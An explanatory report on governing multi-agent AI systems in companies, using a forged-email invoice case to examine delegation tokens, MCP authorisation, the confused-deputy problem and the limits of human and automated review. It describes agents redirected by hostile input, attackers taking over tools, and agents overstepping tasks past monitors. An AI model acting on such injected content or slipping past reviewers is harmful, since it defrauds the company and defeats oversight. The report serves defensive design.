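Companies usually assess a system's risks before they approve it for use. Reid and colleagues describe a bottleneck in this process, which conventionally requires a full list of the system's activities. An agent with a broad remit has no such list. If three agents have ten tools each, there are 30 possible actions at every step and 30⁶, or 729 million, possible sequences of six steps. Most of these are nonsensical and no agent would attempt them, but the assessor can't tell in advance which of the others the agents will take, and the sequence may differ from run to run.

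Many agentic systems never leave the experimental stage, because assessors won't authorise behaviour that they can't characterise. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agents until their activities can be listed again. For example, in the industries that Reid and colleagues consulted, some of the agents that deal with outsiders extract information from submitted documents. Others answer customers' questions by following a handbook, and refuse when they find no relevant source. Such systems can be worth a lot at high volume, but they don't do the open-ended work that a company might want an agent for.

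Assessors who refuse to approve a system that nobody can describe are arguably doing their job. The bigger weakness is that risk assessments cover only agents introduced as projects. Reid and colleagues note that software suppliers are building agents into everyday office tools, which gives non-technical staff access to them by default. An insurer could spend months assessing a claims agent while its employees' new assistants pass documents to each other without any assessment.

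Reid and colleagues raise two possible ways to adapt. A company could approve an agent's plans instead of approving the agent. An agent investigating missing deliveries would submit a plan for each case, but it would have to revise the plan whenever it found something unexpected, and somebody would have to read every revision. Alternatively, a company could treat the agent like an apprentice and give it wider responsibilities as it does good work. This would spread the assessment over time, but much of the evidence might no longer apply after a change of model version. The company also can't punish an agent or hold it to account for careless work, as it could an apprentice.

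A more promising approach is to list the outcomes that the company wants to prevent, since there are far fewer of them than there are possible activities. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a method of this kind, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Safety engineers use it to find accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. For the invoice case, it might go like this:

1. Name the loss: the company's money reaches a thief.
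2. Find an action that could cause it: releasing a payment.
3. Ask when that action is unsafe: the bank details are new and nobody has called the supplier.
4. Work backwards to how the agents could end up there: one agent takes the details from an email, another saves them, and a third trusts the saved entry.

The analyst doesn't need to examine 729 million sequences, because every sequence that ends in an unsafe payment includes the same action. A safeguard on that action covers all of them, including the ones nobody imagined. However, STPA depends on somebody anticipating the loss. It suits payments well, but an analyst might not have anticipated the AI Village's imaginary mailing list, which involved no payment and took up four days of the agents' time. The agencies also give no results from companies that have tried STPA on agents, so the case for it relies on its logic and its record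 elsewhere.

### Four practices and three audit questions

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that become harder when agents interact: authorisation, attribution, oversight and evaluation. These roughly correspond to the three audit questions.

Authorisation and attribution both help establish who approved a behaviour. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. For a single agent, this mostly means comparing its actions with its permissions. In a group, an agent can get something done that it has no permission to do by asking another agent. The assistant in the invoice case could not edit the supplier's entry or release money, but it got both done through two handoffs.

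Attribution approaches the question from the other end, after the event, and even a complete log may not reveal which step was decisive.

Oversight and evaluation mainly concern the safeguards. Oversight means that the people responsible can see what agents are doing, understand it and intervene. With more agents, reviewers have more activity to read, and it is harder to follow because the reasons for a decision are scattered across several agents. Evaluation means establishing that a system is fit for purpose, before and during use. Agents that pass individual tests can still fail when they work together.

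Authorisation and evaluation each answer only part of the remaining question, about conditions. Authorisation sets the limits of a permission, and evaluation shows the circumstances in which an agent works. In a group of agents, however, the relevant condition is often something another agent did earlier. The payments agent's software can check the $10,000 limit by itself, but to detect that the bank details came from an unconfirmed email, it needs information from the agent two steps earlier. This may be why companies can readily answer the question for the limit but not for the bank details.

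### The case for extending what exists

Some people with experience of regulation doubt that agents require much that is new. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The OCC likewise tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI adds to existing risks such as credit and compliance risk. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to handle agent security "within established cyber security frameworks", reasoning that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems".

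Much of existing governance still applies to interacting agents, because companies have always had to coordinate people who make mistakes. Reid and colleagues put more weight on what is new, but they agree that segregation of duties, minimum permissions, audit trails and supplier checks all carry over. In the invoice case, the company already had the right rule about calling the supplier but needed software to enforce it. Any competent finance team could have specified that software without a theory of multi-agent systems. Existing frameworks also come with staff, budgets and the authority to stop a project, which a new AI committee would have to fight for.

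Some existing safeguards, such as segregation of duties, depend on how people behave. A company might have one agent edit supplier records and another release payments. With human staff, this separation works because a fraudster needs a colleague's help, and the colleague may notice something odd, refuse or fear dismissal. The payments agent has no job to lose, tends to treat another agent's request as legitimate, and may run on the same model as the agent whose work it should question. The agents have separate permissions but don't judge requests independently, so a single email can trigger both the record change and the payment.

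Giving each agent only the permissions it needs for its job, often called least privilege, limits the damage any one agent can do. It would not have prevented the payment, because each agent already had only those permissions. A company can use supplier checks to find out whether a vendor's agent is sound, but not how it will behave alongside agents the vendor has never seen. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can appear in every copy of an agent at once, and that a failure can spread faster than a person can step in.

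The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners concede much of this elsewhere in the same guidance. They write that "Traditional component-level analysis is insufficient" and that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents. These statements are compatible with extending existing frameworks, because a company's security team can keep its responsibilities, identity systems and incident procedures as long as it analyses the agents together. The argument for extending those frameworks is therefore convincing about who should do the work and with which tools, but much less convincing about what they should examine, because a single agent is usually too small a unit.

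### What guidance written for agents asks

The Five Eyes text is one of several guidance documents now written specifically for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and the Australian Government has issued an addendum on agents to its technical standard for government AI. Companies can also have their agents certified against AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest because it also works on insurance for agents.

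| Guidance | Who approved the behaviour? | Under what conditions? | With which safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes (Australian Signals Directorate) | Policies name who owns the risk. Agents delegate only with approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Software checks permissions at each request, and access widens in phases. | Separate roles, strict limits on handoffs, human approval for high-impact actions, rollback. |
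| Singapore's framework | People are accountable and approve actions at defined checkpoints. | The company limits autonomy, tools and data before deployment. | Testing before use, monitoring afterwards, and agents in the company's own identity system. |
| Australia's addendum (Australian Government) | A person is accountable for outcomes, including those of multi-agent systems. | Agencies define each agent's actions and decisions, and should define what its memory may hold. | Monitoring of the full system, including outside agents, and human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions. |
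| AIUC-1 | A named lead approves system changes that need formal review. | The company limits agents' access and tool calls. | Regular outside testing and a log of the full chain of actions. |

None of the four legally binds private companies. The Australian addendum sets out what government agencies "must" and "should" do, and AIUC-1 applies only to companies that seek its certificate. Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1 requires logging of the execution chain.

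The Australian addendum comes closest to addressing the problem in the invoice case, because it requires a person to be accountable for what a group of agents produces together. An auditor would then have somebody to question, but that person may not have considered or approved the agents' combined behaviour beforehand. The Five Eyes text is stronger on approval, since a record of who granted which permission would let an investigator trace authority from agent to agent. But every permission in the chain could be properly granted, as in the invoice case, without anybody having reviewed the chain as a whole.

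Some government advice relies on checks that may be unreliable. The Five Eyes agencies suggest having several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a human for high-stakes ones. Models make many of the same mistakes, so approval from three agents may be little more reliable than approval from one. The Australian Government suggests prompting agents to "think step-by-step" and keeping the output as a record of their reasoning. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it acts on, as Reid and colleagues warn.

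The Five Eyes advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks also seems at odds with practice, since some organisations in EY's survey already let agents initiate financial transactions. Those organisations can hardly follow the text as a whole, though much of its detail on permissions and handoffs would still help them.

NIST may eventually offer something more specific. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, which overlays adapt to particular kinds of system. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper for a set of AI overlays, whose proposed use cases include multi-agent systems. In early December 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had no draft of the multi-agent overlay. The only outline there, from January, covers predictive AI. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October to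 comply with the executive order on super intelligence.

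## Who approved the behaviour?

Under much of the guidance for agents, companies should record who granted which permission. That record helps an auditor only if it links an action in an application back to a person. In the invoice case, the chain runs from the employee to the assistant, which acted as orchestrator, then to the payments agent and the finance application. The finance application's log may show almost none of even this short chain. How much it shows depends mainly on how the payments agent logs in.

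### Three ways to log in

Suppose all the company's finance software shares one service account, "finance-automation". The log then shows that finance-automation paid a supplier $8,400 at 10:42. An auditor can find out who created the account and who set its permissions, but can't tell from the entry which program made the payment or which employee asked for it.

If the payments agent uses the employee's own login, the log shows her name, just as it would if she had made the payment herself. She appears to have chosen to send money to an account she had never seen, and nothing in the log would help her show otherwise. Agents that click through an application's ordinary screens usually leave this kind of record, because the application can hardly distinguish them from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards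 body, calls an agent's use of a person's login impersonation and recommends replacing it with explicit delegation.

In the third arrangement, the payments agent has its own identity, a register links that identity to a named owner, and each request also includes the employee's name. The log entry might read "payments-agent, on behalf of employee@example.com". The auditor can ask the employee what she requested and ask the owner why the agent has permission to release money. If the same agent also looks for overdue invoices overnight, it makes those requests without an employee asking, so the log needs to show whether each request was made on an employee's behalf.

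Agents that serve a whole team don't fit any of these arrangements well. In an example from South, a chief financial officer lets an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because she can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. The safe rule would be for the agent to use only the permissions that every member of the channel has, but in late 2025 South knew of no popular protocol that supported shared agents.

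### Registers of agents and owners

The third arrangement needs an up-to-date list of agents and their owners. Several identity vendors now sell such registers. According to South, products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID are meant to let companies discover, approve and audit agents much as they do staff accounts, but different vendors' systems don't work together well. Using a register doesn't transfer responsibility for the agents to the vendor. Microsoft tells customers that hosting changes where an agent's code runs, "not who owns the outcome", and leaves them responsible for application permissions and business effects.

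Many companies already use a protocol called SCIM to create, change and remove staff accounts across applications. A draft extension would give agents their own type of entry, with owners and group memberships, so that companies could manage them through the same process. This matters most when an agent's owner leaves. If the payments agent's owner resigns and nobody takes over, the agent keeps its permissions, but the person listed as its owner can no longer answer for it.

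### How a token names the person and the agent

Many business applications accept requests from other software through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing her password. An authorisation server, often part of the company's identity provider (the service where staff sign in), issues the program a token. This short signed record typically lists the person, the application that should accept it, the kinds of request it allows (its scope) and its expiry time.

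Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define a way to swap one token for another as work moves along a chain. For the invoice, it could go like this:

1. The assistant holds a token that names the employee as the person and the assistant as the actor. It sends this token to the payments agent along with the invoice.
2. The finance application wouldn't accept that token, because it is valid only at the payments agent. So the payments agent sends it to the authorisation server, with a second token that proves the agent's own identity.
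3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy on who may act for whom.
4. The server issues a new token for the finance application, which names the employee and both agents.

Without its expiry time and signature, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "scope": "payment.release",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
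    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The outer `act`, short for "actor", identifies the agent acting now. Each `act` nested inside it identifies the previous agent in the chain, so the earliest agent is innermost.

This token would help an auditor, but the standard lets the finance application consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". The application can log that an assistant with access to email started the chain, but refusing the payment for that reason would violate the standard. A company that wants to block such payments has to enforce that rule somewhere else.

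The second token in step 2 is also optional. Jones and colleagues note that if the payments agent sends only the employee's token, the result can only be impersonation. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout and still have logs that show only the employee's name.

### Where the chain breaks

RFC 8693 allows for an actor chain but doesn't require anyone to keep it intact. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the RFC has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain across several exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar gap across token types, which encourages companies to use private conventions that other companies' software may not support. Both documents propose fixes, but they are still drafts, not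 standards.

The chain often breaks at connectors. Many agents reach applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which South describes as the leading standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server sits between the agent and the application and turns "pay this invoice" into requests that the finance software can process. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 28 version, forbids the server from passing on the token it received from the agent's side. If the application needs a token, the server must use a separate one from the application's own authorisation server.

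The ban improves security, because a token that worked everywhere would let any server act as the user at all the others. But it splits the chain across two tokens and doesn't ensure that the second includes the names in the first. If the MCP server makes the second request with its own service account, the finance application's log will again show only "finance-automation". South reported in 2025 that this second login often relied on custom code, so an auditor would have to check each connector separately.

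Older applications cause a similar break. A company can put a gateway in front of one to swap a detailed token for the simple key that the application expects. The gateway's log then records the employee and the agents, but the application's log records only the key.

Cross-application authorisation improved in 2026. Under the standard Model Context Protocol (MCP) arrangement, each employee approves each connection herself. MCP's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that an extension that moves this decision to the company's identity provider was stable. An administrator chooses which groups and roles may use a server. When an employee signs in, her AI program gets a signed statement from the identity provider and exchanges it for a token at the server's authorisation server, without showing her a consent screen. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension,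 and Anthropic has built it into Claude. Among applications, Asana and Figma support it, and Atlassian had it in private beta in July.

This gives an auditor one record of who may connect to what. But the approver is now an administrator, who may have let everyone in accounts connect to the finance application months before the payment. The signed statement confirms the user's identity, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. If the application receives only that identity, it still can't identify which of several agents behind the user's AI program made the request.

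### Proposals for a fuller record

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the person, and another describes the agent, including its known limitations. The person signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. This would let an application check the agent's authority instead of inferring it from a login.

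*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, has fields for the most recent delegator of authority, the purpose of the delegation and the full chain. A purpose such as "pay INV-2071 to the supplier's usual account" would reflect what the employee wanted more closely than a bare permission. However, the proposal requires only the most recent delegator, recommends stating the purpose and makes the full chain optional, so a company could comply and still omit the assistant from the record.

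NIST is considering the same problems. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), outlined a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SCIM, could apply to agents inside companies. The paper gives no guidance yet and consists mostly of questions, including how a company should link an agent's identity to a person's when that person has to authorise an action, and how it can give an agent the minimum permissions if nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk in November, reports more than 600 formal responses. Many companies evidently have views on these questions, but there is no agreed answer that a company could show an auditor.

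### Authority that can only shrink

A complete chain shows where authority came from, but it doesn't stop an agent from passing on too much. To prevent that, a company needs a rule, which South calls scope attenuation, that an agent can pass on only authority it holds. If the assistant holds the set A and passes the set B to the payments agent, then B must be a subset of A (B ⊆ A). If the payments agent also has its own limit, C, then for this task it can do only what is in both B and C (B ∩ C).

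To apply the rule to the invoice case, a company has to make an awkward choice. The table gives each agent's original permissions and two ways to change them.

| Agent | Original permissions | Authority delegated by an accounts clerk | Requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Read email and invoices | Read email and INV-2071, read and edit supplier S-118, release up to $8,400 | Read email and INV-2071, request a supplier change, request a payment |
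| Supplier-records agent | Read and edit suppliers | Read and edit S-118 | Read and edit suppliers, on the finance department's authority |
| Payments agent | Read suppliers and invoices, release up to $10,000 | Read S-118 and INV-2071, release up to $8,400 | Read suppliers and invoices, release up to $10,000, on the finance department's authority |

The assistant's original permissions don't let it edit suppliers or release money, so under a strict narrowing rule it could not pass that authority to other agents. The supplier-records agent could do nothing for it, and the payments agent could only read the invoice. The rule would have stopped the payment to the new account, but also every correct payment that anyone asked the assistant to arrange.

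One way to avoid this is to start with someone who has more authority. Suppose the employee is an accounts clerk who may edit supplier records and release up to $10,000. She gives the assistant only the permissions needed for this invoice, and the assistant gives each specialist agent only those needed for its part, so each set of permissions is a subset of the one before. An attacker who took over the payments agent during this task could release at most $8,400. But the original payment still goes through, because it needs no permissions outside these sets. The arrangement also lacks segregation of duties, since the clerk can both change bank details and release payments, and an assistant that reads outside email now has the same combination of permissions.

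The other way is to let the assistant only request supplier changes and payments, while the specialist agents carry them out using authority the finance department gave them. This is closer to how a finance department works with human staff, where anyone can submit an invoice but few people can pay one. It is probably the better design for payments, but the narrowing rule no longer covers the link between the assistant and the payments agent, because the assistant passes on no authority.

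### Checking authority again at each action

Permissions can also change while agents work. Suppose the clerk moves to another department at 11:00, and the payments agent still holds a token from 10:40 that lasts until noon. If the finance application checks only the token, the agent can keep paying invoices in her name for an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

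Cancelling the clerk's original token may not cancel tokens further down the chain, because an exchange under RFC 8693 creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Some newer token formats let an agent create a narrower token without contacting a server. That makes delegation faster but cancellation harder, and South considers the problem largely unsolved. Short expiry times and limits on how many times an agent can use a token reduce the exposure. Stopping sub-agents that are already running is a separate task.

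For privileged actions, such as releasing money, it is safer to check the agent's current authority every time. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that looks up this authority in the same versioned record that covers the organisation's human delegates. If the request passes, the protocol reserves the amount against any overall limit, then gives the agent a credential that works once. Suppose the company's agents may release $15,000 a day in total, and two requests for $8,400 arrive together. If each check counts only the money that has already gone out, both requests pass and the company pays $16,800. Reserving the first $8,400 would block the second request.

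Such checks take time and make every payment depend on a central service. That seems acceptable for payments but perhaps not for every document an agent reads, so a company has to decide which actions count as privileged.

### The confused deputy

In the requests-only design, the payments agent does something for the assistant that the assistant has no authority to do. This makes the design useful, but it also creates an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which a party with authority acts on a request from a party without it, and so lets that party use authority it should not have.

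The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust its actions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

The invoice case doesn't require a compromised tool. If the email with the new bank details was forged, someone with no authority in the company chose the account that the money went to.

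The remedy, where possible, is to apply the narrowing rule again, so that the deputy acts only with the requester's authority. When the requester can't have that authority, as when most employees request a payment, software outside the agent has to check that the requester is allowed to ask and that the required conditions are met before the agent fulfils the request. Telling the payments agent to be suspicious is a poor substitute, since agents tend to accept what other agents send them.

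Standards can fix some of the technical weaknesses. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that the July version of MCP made fixes for confused-deputy failures mandatory. These requirements help ensure that a program has a valid token and the necessary consent, but they don't help when a properly connected assistant requests a payment that the company wouldn't want.

### What a valid chain leaves out

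The payment can still go to an account that nobody has confirmed, even if each agent has its own identity and owner, the payment token identifies the employee and both agents, and the finance application checks current authority before it releases the money.

One reason is that the supplier-records agent doesn't appear in the payment's delegation chain. The assistant asked that agent to change the supplier's entry in a separate request, with a separate token, and the payments agent later read the changed entry. Both chains are valid. The mistake passed between them through the database entry, which is their only link, and delegation chains track authority rather than data.

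Another reason is that the harmful payment uses the same permissions as a correct one. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits the data and tools an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits what it may use them for. They advise companies to rely mainly on resource scoping, because a company can list its resources and ordinary software can enforce the limits. A company can add instructions in plain language, but a model may misread them. This is sound security advice, but the right and wrong payments involve the same supplier, invoice and amount, $8,400. They differ only in whether somebody has called the supplier, so the company needs a rule about the circumstances of the task.

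South and colleagues also suggest a way to preserve a user's limits when one agent makes a request to another. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes the user's limits. The accounting agent replies with its exact interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the system logs that interpretation. This would catch many misunderstandings. But either the user or the project-management agent can approve the interpretation, and if the agent approves it, the log contains an approval that no person gave.

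The same difficulty arises when agents read data. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the combined answer. For example, an employee may be allowed to see the office seating plan and the list of desks to be cleared on Friday, but not to know who is about to lose their job, which an agent could infer by combining the two.

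A valid chain therefore proves that somebody granted access, but not that anybody foresaw or wanted the combined behaviour. Reid and colleagues warn of collective capabilities that no single agent has and no principal has approved.

### Who answers for the combination?

Outsiders usually hold the company responsible for what its agents do. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost because the chatbot was part of its own digital infrastructure. They also think it's uncertain how the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, will adapt to AI agents. But a company that runs all the agents itself will find it hard to blame anyone else, so the practical question is who inside the company should answer for their behaviour.

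The payments agent sent the money, so its owner is an obvious candidate. But she can show that the agent paid a valid invoice, within its limit, to the account in the supplier's entry. The owners of the other two agents can justify their agents' actions equally well. Holding all three owners jointly responsible wouldn't help much, because none of them could see the whole path.

The owner of the finance application has a better claim, because every payment goes through that application and its owner can therefore block any payment, whatever the agents did earlier. But the owner may be an IT manager who has no view on when a supplier needs a phone call. If the harm comes from several applications together, as it might with the seating plan, no single owner is responsible for all of it.

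That leaves the process owner, who here would be the head of accounts payable. This person is responsible for paying suppliers correctly, whether people or software do the work, and already owns the rule about calling suppliers. The process owner is therefore best placed to decide whether agents should take bank details from email at all. Agent owners should still keep their agents within their permissions and report changes, and application owners should make the software enforce the process owner's rules.

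One good objection to this is that the head of accounts payable may not know that employees' assistants have started to forward bank details, and may have no power to stop them. Making someone responsible without that power mostly gives the company somebody to blame. The process owner therefore needs access to the register of agents, a say over new connections to the process, and the authority to suspend an agent. Another good objection is that some combinations arise by accident and belong to no process. The owner of the application where the consequences occur could reasonably answer for these by default, until the company names somebody else. Reid and colleagues observe that when one organisation governs every agent, it can change any of them. It can therefore give some of that power to a named person.

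Naming the owner in advance matters mainly because it gives somebody a reason to look for combinations before they do harm. In the invoice case, it would be enough to ask what the payments agent relies on (the supplier's entry), which agent can change that entry (the supplier-records agent), and who can ask it to (an assistant that reads email from outside the company). Somebody with a good register could answer all three questions in minutes. But the owners of the individual agents have little reason to ask them, and after a loss each has a reason to show that their own part was in order.

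Asking these questions about every pair of agents would be slow, because twenty agents make 190 pairs, most of them harmless. It would be quicker to start from a costly action, such as a payment, and work backwards, as STPA does.

A named owner may not have approved the agents' behaviour, so an auditor should ask what the owner agreed to. The answer should describe the agents' combined behaviour in terms that somebody can check. For the invoice case, it might read: "Agents may copy a supplier's bank details from an email into the supplier's entry and mark them as unconfirmed. No agent may send a payment using unconfirmed details. The head of accounts payable approved this on November 2 and will review it whenever a connected agent gains a new permission." With that entry on file, the $8,400 payment would clearly have breached a decision that a named person had made.

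## When does human review amount to approval?

A process owner can approve how agents should treat bank details in general, but a company may also want a person to review particular payments before they go out. Suppose the company in the invoice case had added such a review. Before the payments agent releases the money, a finance reviewer sees "Pay $8,400 to an approved supplier" above two buttons and clicks "Approve".

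Everything on the reviewer's screen is true, but the screen doesn't show that the bank details are new, that they came from an email, or that nobody has called the supplier. The log now shows that a person approved the payment, but she thought she was approving an ordinary payment to a known supplier.

### What the reviewer needs

For her decision to cover the real payment, she has to see the exact action, the earlier steps that bear on it, and what will follow if she says yes. A better request might look like this:

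```
Proposed:     Pay $8,400 for INV-2071 to supplier S-118, account ending 4417
Rule:         No payment to new bank details without a call to the supplier
History:      Account changed November 30. Source: email. Calls on record: none
If approved:  The money goes to an account nobody has confirmed,
              and the bank may be unable to recall it
Choices:      Approve / Refuse / Hold for a call / Stop all three agents
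```

Software outside the agents should fill this in from its own records, because an agent that misread the email would probably describe it wrongly here too. The software also has to tie the approval to these details, so a later change of account needs a new decision.

The reviewer needs time to read the request and the power to act on it. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and undo actions that aren't yet final. Amazon's platform for building agents lets a person change the details of an action before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some of this power depends on the organisation rather than the software. If a manager complains about every late payment, for example, the reviewer is less free to refuse one.

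Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of the approval screen affect reviewers' judgments. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Eighty unpaid volunteers, split evenly among four kinds of screen, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

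| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

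Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from stating the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval around the adjusted improvement of 7.9 percentage points runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on links across several steps, both fuller screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each. The sample is tiny, but these cases matter most when several agents are involved.

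### Sixty requests an hour

Suppose a company runs 40 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, and it sends 5% of those actions for review. That makes 60 requests an hour (40 × 30 × 0.05). At three minutes each, they take 180 minutes to read, which fully occupies three reviewers. Requests arrive unevenly, so a queue forms whenever several come at once, and the three reviewers have no spare time to clear it. With a fourth reviewer, the average wait would be about a minute and a half, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and varying reading times.

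Two reviewers can clear 40 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 20 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 160 requests are waiting, which is four more hours of work. The reviewers could keep up by spending two minutes on each request. A manager would notice a backlog but might mistake hurried reading for good performance. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per request with their best screen. At that speed, one person could clear all 60 requests in 33 minutes, but would approve about a quarter of the unsafe ones if they judged as the volunteers did.

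More review can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then tires. When the software sent 64% of 125 actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent all of them. The simulation did not test real reviewers, and its result follows from the assumption that they tire in this way.

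### How closely people read

The largest body of evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe and a perfect reviewer would have approved them too.

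In a test for Anthropic, a research vendor put one clearly dangerous command into the permission prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. If three reviewers evenly share 60 requests an hour, each reaches 50 requests in two and a half hours.

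Anthropic used these results to promote its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. They were also busy coding, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A finance reviewer probably falls somewhere in between, because reviewing is her job but she may go weeks without seeing a dangerous request.

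Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect reviewers even before they are tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. The study took about 11 minutes, which is too short for much fatigue, but some people may have approved actions because they wanted them. For example, most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm the flight.

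People do even worse when an attacker has taken over the agent. In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed.

People also admit to reading carelessly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, they probably overstate how carefully people read.

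Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

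Anthropic's more favorable interpretation of its figures is that experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. They interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Watching and intervening is a sensible way to supervise code, which is usually easy to restore, but it works poorly for payments because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

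### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to ask a person only about actions that are risky or hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this arrangement for the company's coding agent. Everyday actions go ahead inside a restricted environment, and riskier ones stop for review. This can greatly reduce the amount of reviewing. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its API appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 40 agents would produce about 10 requests an hour, which would take one reviewer half an hour. Finance agents would surely produce more, since nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering.

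Sorting has a weakness because it is usually done one action at a time. Editing a supplier's entry is easy to undo and looks low-risk, but in the invoice case that edit redirected the payment. A company therefore has to sort actions partly by what they make possible later.

An automated reviewer can reduce the load further. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 720 that would otherwise have interrupted a person. A separate agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases, so only three reached a person. No person consented to the 713 approved actions, but somebody gave the reviewing agent standing authority, and that person should answer for its mistakes. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its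 task, so it will sometimes approve actions it should refuse.

People may think more carefully when approving a whole plan than when approving each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users must have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Still, a plan that read "take the new bank details from the email, update the supplier's entry, pay the invoice" would have shown the reviewer the whole problem in one sentence. But the assistant might have written its plan before it found the email. Approval of a plan should therefore lapse when the agent learns something that changes the plan, although this brings back some of the interruptions of step-by-step approval.

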